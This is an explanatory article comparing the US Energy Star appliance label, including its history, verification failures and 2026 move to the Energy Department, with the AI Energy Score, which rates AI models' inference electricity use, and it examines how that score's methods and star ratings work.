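# The AI Energy Score and its model, the Energy Star label

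## How the Energy Star label works and what it has achieved

The AI Energy Score rates AI models from one to five stars by the electricity they use to answer a fixed set of queries. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, and the software company Salesforce launched it in February 2025 with the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. They based it on Energy Star, the US government's voluntary label for energy-efficient products.

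The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 with computers and monitors. The label now covers more than 70 product categories, and other branches of the programme certify homes, commercial buildings and factories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). Manufacturers take part voluntarily, so a company may still sell a refrigerator that uses too much electricity to qualify, but without the blue logo.

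### Endorsement labels and comparative labels

Energy Star is an endorsement label, which a product earns by meeting a threshold. A comparative label instead places every rated product on a scale. The United States also has a comparative label, the yellow EnergyGuide, which the Federal Trade Commission requires on most household appliances. It shows the appliance's yearly energy use, its estimated yearly running cost, and where that cost falls among similar models. The European Union's label grades appliances from A to G, and Australia's gives more stars for lower energy use.

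An endorsement label is quick to read but omits a good deal of information, since a product that barely meets the threshold carries the same mark as one that far exceeds it. EnergyGuide keeps that information but leaves the shopper with more work. As the economist Sébastien Houde points out in *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2017), its cost estimate uses a national average electricity price, so a careful buyer has to look up the local price and calculate the cost over the appliance's life.

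Letters and stars fall somewhere between the two, and they become less useful as products improve. In the EU, so many appliances reached A that legislators added A+, A++ and A+++, and most of the market was soon in those new grades. In March 2021 the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, with lamps following in September. It set the requirements high enough that almost no products qualified for an A at first. A machine once rated A+++ might now be rated C, even though the machine itself had not changed.

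### From product category to threshold

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Program Strategic Vision and Guiding Principles* (2012) gives the fullest account of how Energy Star deals with the same problem. EPA first decides whether a product category should have a label. Either each unit must save a lot of energy, as with restaurant kitchen equipment, or people must buy many units, as with laptops. The models on sale must also differ in how much energy they use. EPA sets no specification if they all use about the same amount, or if a single manufacturer holds the patent on the only efficient design.

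The next step is a test procedure. The Department of Energy (DOE) writes most of these, and where it can, it relies on the tests it already uses for the federal minimum efficiency standards that many appliances must meet. EPA then sets the threshold, as a rule of thumb at the level that the best 25% of models on the market reach when the specification takes effect. For refrigerators, the threshold is a margin below the legal limit on electricity use. EPA also considers price. If the efficient model costs more, lower bills should pay back the difference, generally within two to five years.

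Some products save energy by doing their job badly, such as a dim lamp or a dishwasher that leaves food on the plates. To exclude them, EPA includes performance requirements in many specifications, such as brightness, noise, start-up time, lifetime and warranty. In 2005, after consumers complained about the colour of the light from efficient fixtures, it added limits on colour variation. EPA also divides a category when the machines in it do different jobs, so that a large-format colour printer is not compared with a small monochrome one. It tries not to divide products by technology when they do the same job. When flat LCD monitors began to replace cathode-ray tubes, EPA set one limit for both, which was lower because LCDs used less energy.

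The last step is to tighten the specification. The star is of little use to shoppers once most models carry it, so EPA reviews a specification as the market share of qualifying products grows. Under the 2012 principles, EPA does this when the share reaches about 35% or after three years, whichever comes first, with a two-year cycle for fast-moving electronics. EPA's *How a Product Earns the ENERGY STAR Label* gives 50% as the general threshold for a review.

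Reviews do not always run on schedule, though. EPA left its television requirements unchanged for some time after qualifying sets passed 90% of the market, because the next big saving was in the power a set uses while it is on, and there was no agreed way to measure that fairly across technologies. In 2006 EPA lowered the required efficiency for oil furnaces from 90% to 83%, because builders in the Northeast could not find furnaces that met the requirement and were installing ones at the legal minimum of 78%. EPA sometimes drops a category altogether. It dropped traffic signals after Congress made the Energy Star level law in 2005, because too little was left to save, and it dropped most lighting at the end of 2024.

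### Money behind the mark

Almost 90% of Americans recognise the logo, as NPR reported in *The Trump administration seeks to eliminate or privatize the Energy Star program* (2025). Government purchasing rules and financial incentives also encourage sales of labelled products. US law requires federal agencies to buy products that carry the star or that DOE has designated as efficient, with narrow exceptions. The 2009 stimulus act put nearly $300 million into state rebates for Energy Star appliances and raised the tax credits for efficient home improvements, many of which labelled products could qualify for. Houde counted 44 states that paid rebates on certified refrigerators in 2010 and 2011, with an average of $128 and a maximum of $600. The number of electric utilities offering their own rebates rose from 87 in 2008 to 133 in 2010.

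These incentives make the label valuable to manufacturers. They also make its effect harder to study, because some sales that seem to result from the label are actually due to the incentives.

### What the savings figures measure

EPA credits participants in the programme with saving 520 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, cutting utility bills by $42 billion and avoiding 400 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, the year of its most recent annual figures. A coalition of about thirty organisations that includes ASHRAE (2026), the society of heating and cooling engineers, says the electricity saved equals about 12% of US demand, and cites EPA's figure of more than $500 billion in total savings since 1992.

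To calculate the savings from products, EPA estimates how many more qualifying units people bought than they would have without the label. It multiplies that number by the energy each unit saves compared with a conventional model, and adds up the savings over the years the units stay in use. Sales and energy use can be checked, but after three decades of the label, sales without it can only be forecast, and the total depends on that forecast. The headline figures also include savings from buildings and factories, so they do not measure the effect of the product label alone.

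ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* cites a larger estimate from stakeholders, of $35 billion in yearly savings and about $900 saved for every federal dollar. These figures imply a cost of about $39 million a year, which is roughly the programme's own budget. The ratio therefore leaves out the extra money buyers paid for efficient products and the money states and utilities spent on rebates, so it should not be read as a return on investment.

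### What buyers and manufacturers do

Independent economists have mostly studied the narrower question of whether the star changes behaviour. Houde used a large American appliance retailer's sales records from 2008 to 2011, when many refrigerators lost the star without changing in any other way. In April 2008 EPA raised the required margin from 15% to 20% below the federal limit, and 1,278 of the 2,524 models on the US market lost the label. Another 21 models lost it in January 2010 over faulty testing. Houde could therefore compare the same model in the same store with and without the star.

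In his basic model, a refrigerator's value to the buyer is its quality, minus a weight times its price, minus a second weight times its electricity cost, plus a bonus for the star and an allowance for rebates. Dividing the bonus by the price weight gives the star's value in dollars. For households with incomes under $50,000, the bonus is 0.125 and the price weight is 0.416 per hundred dollars, so the star is worth about $30. It is worth about $45 to the middle income group and about $57 to the richest, on refrigerators that cost around $1,300.

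Those averages combine buyers who behave very differently. A second model divides them into those who weigh local running costs, those who rely on the Energy Star label, and those who ignore energy use.

| Household income | Weigh running costs | Go by the star | Ignore energy | What star-followers pay for the star, beyond expected energy savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
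| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 and over | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The last column looks far too high. In Houde's 2008 data, certified refrigerators used an average of 500 kilowatt-hours a year and uncertified ones 568. At the average electricity price of 11.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, that difference is worth less than $8 a year, or about $138 over an 18-year life. By 2010 the difference had shrunk to 24 kilowatt-hours, worth less than $3 a year. These averages mix sizes and designs, so they are only a rough guide to what a given buyer would save. Richard Newell and Juha Siikamäki reached a similar result in 2014 with an online survey in which people made hypothetical choices. Houde reports that they found the label had a large effect on those choices, and that people would pay more for it than the energy savings justify. People can easily overstate what they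 would pay in a hypothetical choice, so the agreement with actual purchases gives the survey result some support.

It is less clear why people overpay. They may enjoy doing something for the environment, in which case they get what they pay for, or they may wrongly take the star as a sign of general quality. Houde cannot distinguish between these explanations with his data. If he treats the extra as a mistake and holds products and prices fixed, the label leaves the average buyer worse off by about $5 in the two lower income groups and $12 in the highest. A small loss remains even with the extra taken out, because some people rely on the star when they would otherwise have worked out the running cost. These estimates leave out the pollution avoided, which was the main reason for having a label.

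Manufacturers also respond to the label. Houde's plot of refrigerators on the market by size and electricity use shows them clustered along two lines, the federal minimum efficiency standard and the Energy Star threshold. After the 2008 revision, manufacturers moved their product lines to the new threshold within a year or two. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examines this behaviour. A summary of an earlier version, in E2e's *Working Papers* (2018), adds that manufacturers charge more for certified refrigerators, and that the premium matches what the average buyer will pay for the star. Manufacturers therefore capture most of the label's value to shoppers.

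The crowding is the best evidence that Energy Star has an effect. Manufacturers have no engineering reason to stop at exactly 20% below the legal limit, so a cluster of refrigerators just past that point would be very odd without the label. The crowding also shows the weakness of a single threshold, since a manufacturer gains little by going further. Houde warns in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that such labels can crowd out high quality. In a simulated refrigerator market without the star, most models just meet the federal minimum, competition is stiffer, and people buy cheaper refrigerators that use more electricity.

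The label therefore seems to have made American refrigerators more efficient than they would otherwise have been, at some cost to the people who bought them. Refrigerators are only one of more than 70 categories, and a relatively simple one, because they run all day whatever their owners do. This evidence lends some support to the direction of EPA's savings estimate, but it is of little use in judging whether $42 billion is the right size.

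### The gas-powered alarm clock

All of this assumes that a product with the star meets the threshold. For most of the programme's first two decades, EPA and DOE largely relied on manufacturers to say whether their products did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the system between June 2009 and March 2010 and published the results in *Energy Star Program* (2010). Its investigators invented four companies, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and obtained the label for 15 of the 20 fictitious products they submitted.

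One of the products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials admitted that probably nobody had read its description, since the efficiency numbers on the form looked plausible. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. An "air room cleaner", pictured on the company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it, was approved in 11 days. Real businesses found one of the fictitious companies on the Energy Star website and asked to place large recurring orders for its power adapter.

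Only four of the 20 products fell under a rule that required independent verification. Officials checked with the outside body about two of them, a light bulb and a ventilating fan, and rejected both. For the third, the air cleaner, they accepted an e-mail from the applicant. The fourth application never got an answer. GAO did not test the checks made after products go on sale, so its result covers only initial approval. At that stage, fakes were rejected when the rules required outside confirmation and an official sought it.

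EPA and DOE had already begun planning a stricter system. Since 2011, every product has needed an independent body to certify that it meets the requirements, based on tests in a laboratory that EPA recognises. The certifiers also retest a share of the certified models each year at the manufacturers' expense. They choose at least half at random and can pick the rest on suspicion, including at a competitor's request. DOE also runs its own programme, which targets likely offenders.

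### When the test is not the kitchen

Independent testing stops people from inventing numbers, but it does less to catch products that perform better in the laboratory than at home. The original federal test for dishwashers used clean dishes. In the 1990s manufacturers introduced sensors that detect how dirty the load is and shorten the cycle for cleaner loads, so a machine with such a sensor would use much less energy in the test than it would at home. DOE added soiled dishes to the test for those machines in 2003, and EPA then reset its thresholds using the new data.

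After competitors complained, LG Electronics and DOE agreed in November 2008 on how to test certain LG refrigerators. They then went to court over the agreement, and DOE ordered LG to remove the Energy Star label from some of its refrigerators by 20 January 2010. The 21 models in Houde's study lost their certification that month, after EPA found that the wrong test procedure had understated their electricity use. GAO also noted warnings from *Consumer Reports* and DOE's inspector general that manufacturers could use a product's computer controls to manipulate its test results.

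The problem with programmable thermostats was how owners used them. Labeled models were supposed to save 10 to 30% on heating and cooling, and could do so if households programmed them properly, but field studies suggested that actual savings were much lower. EPA suspended the category and began work on a measure of how easy the thermostats were to use.

### The attempt to end it, and the move to the Energy Department

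In May 2025 the Associated Press article *EPA plans to eliminate Energy Star* (Phillis and St. John, 2025) revealed a plan to abolish the EPA offices that run the programme. The White House's budget proposal included no EPA money for the programme. At a congressional hearing that month EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, doubted his agency's savings figure and said he expected to find that staff were "taking credit for a heck of a lot more than they should". He also favoured handing the programme to a private operator. When NPR later asked what he had found, an EPA spokeswoman replied that it was unclear how economic activity with the programme compared with activity without it, and called Energy Star "essentially a government-sponsored advertising regime".

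Her question is fair, and the refrigerator studies address much the same one. But EPA offered no competing estimate, and the $500 billion claim stayed on its website.

More than 1,000 companies, local governments and other organisations had signed a letter defending the programme, and Congress sided with them. The 2026 budget requires EPA to spend at least $33,024,000 on Energy Star. The House passed it by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, Michigan Public reported in *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026), though those votes were on a large package in which Energy Star was a very small item. The sum is close to recent years' funding but well below the $44.2 million EPA had for the programme in 2015. By the time the budget passed, the programme had lost many of its staff and new certifications had slowed.

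A few weeks later, on 3 March, EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* took effect, making DOE the programme's lead agency for ten years. The agreement is not binding, and either agency can leave with a year's notice. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond wrote in *DOE's Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* that the move made some sense because DOE already writes the tests and enforces the minimum standards, but noted that the agreement does not explain how money that Congress gave to EPA will reach DOE. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee has again proposed about $33 million for the programme, still through EPA.

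On 28 August, EPA and DOE released their plan to transfer Energy Star to DOE. DOE takes over the trademark and the partnership agreements, including those with Canada, Japan and Switzerland, and is to receive the databases by July 2027, according to *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026) by ASA, a trade association of plumbing and heating suppliers. Freedman (2026), in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, found some optimism among the label's backers, one of whom pointed to DOE's success with a similar partnership on buildings.

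The plan also acknowledges that EPA has not worked on updating specifications since early 2025, a point the Congressional Research Service noted in its update of 9 November 2026. Without updates, the label becomes less selective in any category where qualifying products are gaining market share. The future of the federal efficiency limits is also uncertain. Walton (2026) reported in *DOE wants to 'permanently end' appliance efficiency requirements* that DOE proposed a rule to do so in July. EPA has defined the refrigerator threshold as a percentage below the federal limit, so DOE will need another baseline if that limit is removed.

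## How the AI Energy Score is measured and what it has found

The researchers who created the AI Energy Score took the idea from Energy Star, and in 2024 they called their project AI Energy Star. The test software they give to developers is still named "energy_star". In August 2024, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce and several colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI chatbots should have energy ratings, as light bulbs do. Hugging Face then entered the project for the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris in February 2025. The entry, the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025), also lists Meta among the partners.

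The project had its present name by the time of the summit. It opened with a public leaderboard of 166 models across 10 tasks (Hugging Face, *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, 2025). Unlike Energy Star, which is an endorsement label, the AI Energy Score is a comparative label, and even the least efficient model on the leaderboard gets a star.

The score covers inference, or running a trained model to answer queries. Most inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Text models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, but a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, is available only through its maker's service.

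### The test

AI Energy Score tests models on ten tasks, including generating text, transcribing speech, captioning images and spotting objects in photographs. According to its documentation, the team picked the tasks that were most popular on Hugging Face's site. Each task has a fixed set of 1,000 queries, drawn equally from three existing datasets. For text generation, these are WikiText, OSCAR and UltraChat, and the queries average about 370 tokens.

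Each model runs through the 1,000 queries ten times on Nvidia H100s, a type of GPU common in data centres, and the project averages the results. The model receives its queries one at a time (a batch size of 1), although commercial services usually process many together. A program called CodeCarbon records the electricity used to prepare the input, read it and generate the answer, and the score is the sum of the three in watt-hours (Wh) per 1,000 queries. CodeCarbon also measures the computer's main processor and memory, but only GPU energy counts towards the stars, because the GPU is the only part that is the same in every test.

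The score does not measure the quality of a model's answers. The most efficient small text model on the leaderboard is distilgpt2, a cut-down version of a 2019 model that would be a poor choice for a chatbot today. The documentation advises users to look up accuracy and speed separately.

Because text models vary widely in size, the project divides them into three classes by the hardware they need. Class A models fit on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, Class B models on one H100 with 80 gigabytes, and Class C models need several H100s. The documentation lists the corresponding size limits as 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for Class A and 66 billion for Class B.

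Those limits look twice as high as they should be. The project runs text models at two bytes per parameter and allows 20% extra memory for overhead, so a model with 20 billion parameters needs 20 × 2 × 1.2 = 48 gigabytes, twice what the consumer card has. On the same assumptions, an H100 can hold about 33 billion parameters. The high limits may have distorted at least one result. Mixtral-8x7B has about 47 billion parameters, which puts it in Class B. In February 2025 it used 615.39 Wh, while the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5-34B used 56.08 Wh. When a model does not fit on its GPU, parts of it have to be loaded repeatedly from slower memory, which could account for much of the elevenfold difference.

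At launch, developers could submit an open model through an online portal, which tested it automatically. They now request a test in a discussion thread, according to AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal*. Makers of closed models run the test on their own H100s, using the project's software container, and upload the logs. They must agree that the logs are accurate and unaltered, and that the tested model is the one they offer to customers.

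### How a model gets its stars

Each task and each class of text model has its own scale. The project divides the range from the lowest energy use to the highest into five equal bands, giving five stars to models in the lowest band and one star to those in the highest.

In February 2025, the 32 text models in Class A used between 1.31 Wh (distilgpt2) and 28.74 Wh (Microsoft's phi-4). Dividing that range into five equal bands makes each band (28.74 − 1.31) / 5 = 5.49 Wh wide. A model got five stars up to 6.80 Wh, four up to 12.28, three up to 17.77, two up to 23.25, and one above that. The ratings of all 32 models match these cutoffs.

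The project added 12 more Class A models in December 2025. Their energy use varied much more widely, from 4.20 Wh for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B to 81.82 Wh for IBM's granite-4.0-h-tiny. Dividing this range into five equal bands, as before, makes each band 15.52 Wh wide, with five stars up to 19.72 Wh and four up to 35.25 Wh. All 12 ratings again fit these bands. But AI Energy Score's current leaderboard lists both groups together, so Google's gemma-3-4b has four stars at 34.39 Wh, while phi-4, from the earlier group, used less energy and has one star.

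The documentation does not mention a separate scale for each cohort, but one can be inferred fairly safely from the figures, because a single scale for all 44 models would change many of their star ratings. The table shows the stars six of these models have on the leaderboard and those they would get under two other calculations.

| Model | Cohort | Wh per 1,000 queries | Stars on the leaderboard | Stars if the December cohort had no granite-4.0-h-tiny | Stars on one scale for both cohorts |
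|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | February | 17.38 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| phi-4 | February | 28.74 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | December | 18.42 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | December | 27.12 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| gemma-3-4b | December | 34.39 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| granite-4.0-h-tiny | December | 81.82 | 1 | – | 1 |

One model, granite-4.0-h-tiny, made the December ratings generous. Without it, the range would end at 34.39 Wh and the bands would be 6.04 Wh wide, close to February's. Nine of the other 11 models would lose at least one star, and gemma-3-4b would drop from four to one. Granite's high energy use is surprising because IBM designed it to run efficiently, using only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The test software may have handled its unusual design badly.

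Large models show the same mismatch. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has one star even though it used less energy (1,273.55 Wh) than Llama-2-70b (1,648.51 Wh), which has five. The leaderboard's combined list gives both a test date of February 2025, but Z.ai released GLM-4.6 that September, so the date cannot be right for that model.

Equal bands also hide large differences within a single cohort. In extractive question answering, where a model finds the answer in a given passage, 15 of the 18 models have five stars. One very large model, t5-11b, used 178.13 Wh, so the five-star band extends to about 36 Wh. Bert-tiny, at 0.06 Wh, and t5-base, at 34.36 Wh, therefore have the same rating, although t5-base used more than 500 times as much energy.

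The documentation also gives a different rule: the 20% of models that use the most energy get one star, and the 20% that use the least get five. Under this rule, only three or four of the question-answering models would have five stars, and an outlier would not affect other models' ratings. The documentation treats this rule as equivalent to the equal bands, which the leaderboard uses, but the two agree only when models are spread evenly across the range.

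The leaderboard also departs from the documentation in how it treats older ratings. The project is supposed to recalculate all ratings at each update, so that a model's stars reflect its standing among everything tested so far. Yet every Class A model from the February 2025 leaderboard, which AI Energy Score has kept online in a test copy, has the same stars on the current one. Recalculating with equal bands would have raised phi-4 to four stars and given 42 of the 44 models four or five. That would be fair to the older models but would give people little help in choosing between models. Under the 20% rule, phi-4 and gemma-3-4b would both have one star.

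Anyone using the leaderboard is therefore better off with the watt-hours than with the stars, at least for models from the same cohort.

### Reasoning models

The December 2025 edition, which Luccioni and Gamazaychikov announced in *AI Energy Score v2*, added reasoning as a task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and many let the user switch this off. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that, across 40 open models, those that reasoned used on average 30 times as much energy as those that could not reason or had reasoning switched off. The researchers attributed much of the increase to the extra text.

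The first version of the article, which Bloomberg Law (2025) ran under the same title a day earlier, gave the figure as 100 times instead of 30. A correction to one model probably explains the change. An early text in the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2025) gives 308,186 Wh for a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning on, while Metz and Bass later gave 7,626 Wh. The leaderboard's 18 reasoning results average about 6,150 Wh. With the old DeepSeek figure, the average would be about 22,800 Wh, or 3.7 times as high, which is close to the ratio of 100 to 30.

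This suggests that the 30 is a ratio between the averages of two groups, and that a few large models strongly affect those averages. It does not measure the effect of switching reasoning on in a particular model. The five Class A models on both the text-generation and reasoning lists all had larger increases.

| Model | Text generation (Wh) | Reasoning (Wh) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 546.99 | 46 times |
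| gemma-3-4b | 34.39 | 11,811.18 | 343 times |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 4.20 | 1,478.96 | 352 times |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,461.61 | 514 times |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791.22 | 697 times |

Some of these increases may come from the test itself. In pilot runs from October 2024, whose settings Hugging Face has published, each text model had to write exactly ten tokens per query, which is less than a sentence. That limit seems to have still applied in the later results. With reasoning off, Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 18.42 Wh per 1,000 queries, or about 66 joules per query, which an H100 drawing 300 watts uses in less than a quarter of a second. With reasoning on, the same chip would have run for almost two minutes per query. If the limit did still apply, the table partly compares the energy used to write a few words with the energy used to write a complete answer, and a model that wrote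 a full paragraph without reasoning would also have used far more than 18 Wh per 1,000 queries.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models give a better idea of how much energy reasoning uses, because users can set them to low, medium or high effort and the project tested all three. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, used 1,135.59 Wh on low and 5,512.01 Wh on high, nearly five times as much. The larger gpt-oss-120b used 5,312.93 Wh on low and 8,503.62 Wh on high, an increase of 60%.

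A few of the other reasoning figures are hard to believe. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used 300.53 Wh, while Qwen3-30B, from the same family and about an eighth of the size, used 11,130.06 Wh. Either the smaller model generated far more text or the two runs differed in some other way.

### Comparing one year's models with the next

Newer models did not reliably use less energy. In Class A, the newer Apertus-8B used 21.74 Wh, compared with 17.38 Wh for Llama-3.1-8B, but the newer Hunyuan-1.8B used 4.20 Wh, compared with 7.64 Wh for the similarly sized SmolLM-1.7B.

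The hardware and queries stay the same from one edition to the next, so the watt-hour figures are in principle comparable, but the software changed for the December edition, when the project replaced Optimum Benchmark with a new package. The new package can run a model directly or through the kind of server companies use. The description on PyPI's *AI Energy Benchmarks* page cautions against comparing results from the two methods, and the leaderboard has no column showing which one was used.

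The change seems to have mattered a great deal for large models. Meta-Llama-3-70B used 1,719.66 Wh in February, while the slimmed-down DeepSeek model, which has the same size and basic design, used about 50 Wh in December with reasoning off. Microsoft's phi-4, a smaller model, had used 28.74 Wh. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which Microsoft built from phi-4 without changing its size, used 18.42 Wh with reasoning off. Differences like these make it hard to tell from the leaderboard whether AI models are becoming more efficient.

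### Updates since December 2025

Updates are due about every six months, according to the project's documentation. Hugging Face had planned the second edition for September 2025, but it came out on 4 December, ten months after the first. There has been no 2026 edition so far, and the leaderboard still lists December 2025 as its last update.

In May 2026 the project's two leaders left their jobs, Luccioni at Hugging Face and Gamazaychikov at Salesforce, to found the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*. They intend to keep developing the AI Energy Score, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*. Their main release since then has been a set of energy estimates for closed models, published in September. When announcing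 them, the group still recommended the AI Energy Score for measuring open models, although no model released in 2026 has a rating yet.

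## Whether the conditions for a working energy label hold for AI models

The argument for giving AI models an energy label starts from Energy Star's record. Spelled out, it needs six premises:

1. Products on the same scale do the same job.
2. The test predicts how much energy a product uses in service.
3. The label covers the products people actually use.
4. Somebody other than the maker checks the claims.
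5. Buyers see the label and gain by acting on it.
6. More efficient products lower total energy use.

Refrigerators now meet most of these conditions fairly well, although Energy Star operated without routine independent checks for almost two decades. AI models have problems with all six, but some are much easier to fix than others.

### Do the rated models do the same job?

A shopper who wants 1,000 lumens of light can get it from a 75-watt incandescent bulb or an 11-watt LED. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, contrast this with language models, where the more efficient model usually gives worse answers and most users cannot tell how much worse. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a small version of GPT-3 scored 25.9 and the full-size version 43.9.

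EPA sets performance requirements that keep dim lamps out of Energy Star. The AI Energy Score has none, which is why a model as weak as distilgpt2 has five stars. Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* documentation recommends reading the stars alongside figures for accuracy and speed. An engineer choosing among a few models can do that, but a label is supposed to save other people the work of comparing those figures themselves.

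A weak model can also use more energy than a strong one to complete the same task. If a model uses 1 Wh per attempt and succeeds one time in four, a user who retries until it succeeds will use 4 Wh on average, more than with a model that uses 3 Wh and always succeeds. Qu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Right Model, Right Task*, cite a coding test in which a model's failed runs used more than twice as much energy on average as its successful ones. They propose first checking whether a model can do a type of task at the required level, then grading only the models that pass, from A to G, by expected carbon emissions per completed task.

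In their simulation of 2025, users who chose models by energy efficiency alone caused 30.2 million tonnes of CO₂ emissions, 78% more than the 16.9 million from users who matched the model to the task. But current habits caused 47.0 million tonnes in the same simulation, so choosing by efficiency alone would still cut emissions by about a third. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about what users' tasks require and on users noticing when a model fails, since a wrong answer that goes unnoticed uses no extra electricity.

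This problem looks fixable because EPA already divides categories when machines do different jobs. It would be harder to agree on what counts as success in open-ended work such as writing, and the capability levels would need frequent revision as models improve.

### Does the test predict energy in a data centre?

A GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. At a batch size of 1, each reading serves a single answer. A commercial service handles many queries together, so each reading serves many users and the energy per answer falls sharply.

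Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimate the effect for Microsoft. In simplified form, their calculation is:

energy per query = overhead factor × server power × (tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server produces per second)

Suppose an eight-GPU server draws 7.1 kilowatts and produces 2,300 tokens per second across all its users. A 300-token answer then takes 0.13 seconds of server time, or 0.26 Wh, and adding 20% for cooling and other overhead brings this to 0.31 Wh. If the server produced 100 tokens per second for one user and drew the same power, the answer would take about 7 Wh. In practice the server would draw less power, but the answer would still take more than 0.31 Wh.

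Oviedo and colleagues' median estimate for models with more than 200 billion parameters is also 0.31 Wh per query, with half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They conclude that widely cited figures based on unrealistic conditions are 4 to 20 times too high, and they count the AI Energy Score among the sources of those figures. The AI Energy Score's result for Llama 3.1 70B was 1.72 Wh per query, or about 1.01 Wh after they adjust for the lower numerical precision that commercial services can use. Their own estimate is 0.09 Wh, and ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that imitates a busy commercial server, measured 0.04 Wh.

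Batching may not explain the whole difference, because a similar model used only about 0.05 Wh per query after the project changed its test software in December 2025. But that figure may look realistic only because the test seems to have cut answers off at ten tokens, while ML.ENERGY's answers averaged 361.

The best evidence from inside a company comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The figure changes with what it includes:

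| What the figure includes | Wh per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
| AI chips, average across Google's data centres | 0.14 |
| The same, plus main processors and memory | 0.20 |
| The same, plus machines kept idle for busy periods | 0.22 |
| The same, plus cooling and power conversion | 0.24 |

Even the largest figure leaves out training, outside networks and the user's device. Still, the table suggests that measuring only GPU energy is the smaller of the AI Energy Score's two problems. The project proposes adding 30% for the processor and memory and multiplying the result by 1.2 for the building, which gives 1.56 times the GPU energy. Google's figures imply about 1.7 times.

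Google calculated its median by averaging the energy per prompt for each of its models, ranking the models by that average, and taking the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Sending more traffic to a smaller model can therefore lower the median considerably. This may account for part of the 33-fold fall that Google reports for the year to May 2025.

A median is also a poor guide to total use. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated a mix of requests from simple chat to hard problem-solving. The median request used 0.30 Wh but the mean was 0.80 Wh, because the most demanding 10% of requests used 58% of the energy.

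The project defends its fixed test on the grounds that it makes models comparable, even if the absolute figures are unrealistic. A label only needs to rank models correctly, but batching cuts energy use more for some models than for others, which could change the ranking. The ranking is uncertain even on busy servers. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that Mixtral 8x22B uses less energy per query than Llama 3.1 70B (0.06 against 0.09 Wh). ML.ENERGY's measurements, taken from two versions of its benchmark and adjusted for precision, show the opposite (0.11 against 0.04 Wh).

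The AI Energy Score is therefore more useful to someone who runs a model for one person at a time than to someone buying a large commercial service. ML.ENERGY is closer to what that buyer needs. Version 3.0, which ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced in February, added reasoning tasks and covers Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips. However, ML.ENERGY gives no star rating, and its measurement software works only with open models.

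### Are the models people use on the leaderboard?

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have ratings because anyone can download them, but the closed GPT, Claude and Gemini models that most people use have none. Salesforce, a founder of the project, is the main company to have committed to publishing scores. Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts* lists three Salesforce model families among those rated at launch. In Salesforce's launch statement, an executive at the cosmetics company L'Oréal hoped more makers of proprietary models would join.

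AI companies have had little reason to take part. Under an endorsement label, a product that falls short goes without the mark, but a comparative label might publicly give a company's best-known model one star. The companies whose models use the most energy therefore have the most to gain by staying out.

As of September 2026, no AI company had published how its models compare in energy use, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). That month the Sustainable AI Group, the firm Luccioni and Gamazaychikov founded, released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating this from outside the companies.

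The group measured more than 20 open models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs with different hardware and batch sizes. It matches each closed model to the open models with the closest observed performance and uses their measured power curves to estimate its energy per token. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, whose energy use outsiders cannot measure directly, so the group starts from Google's published figure and simulates the range of possible values.

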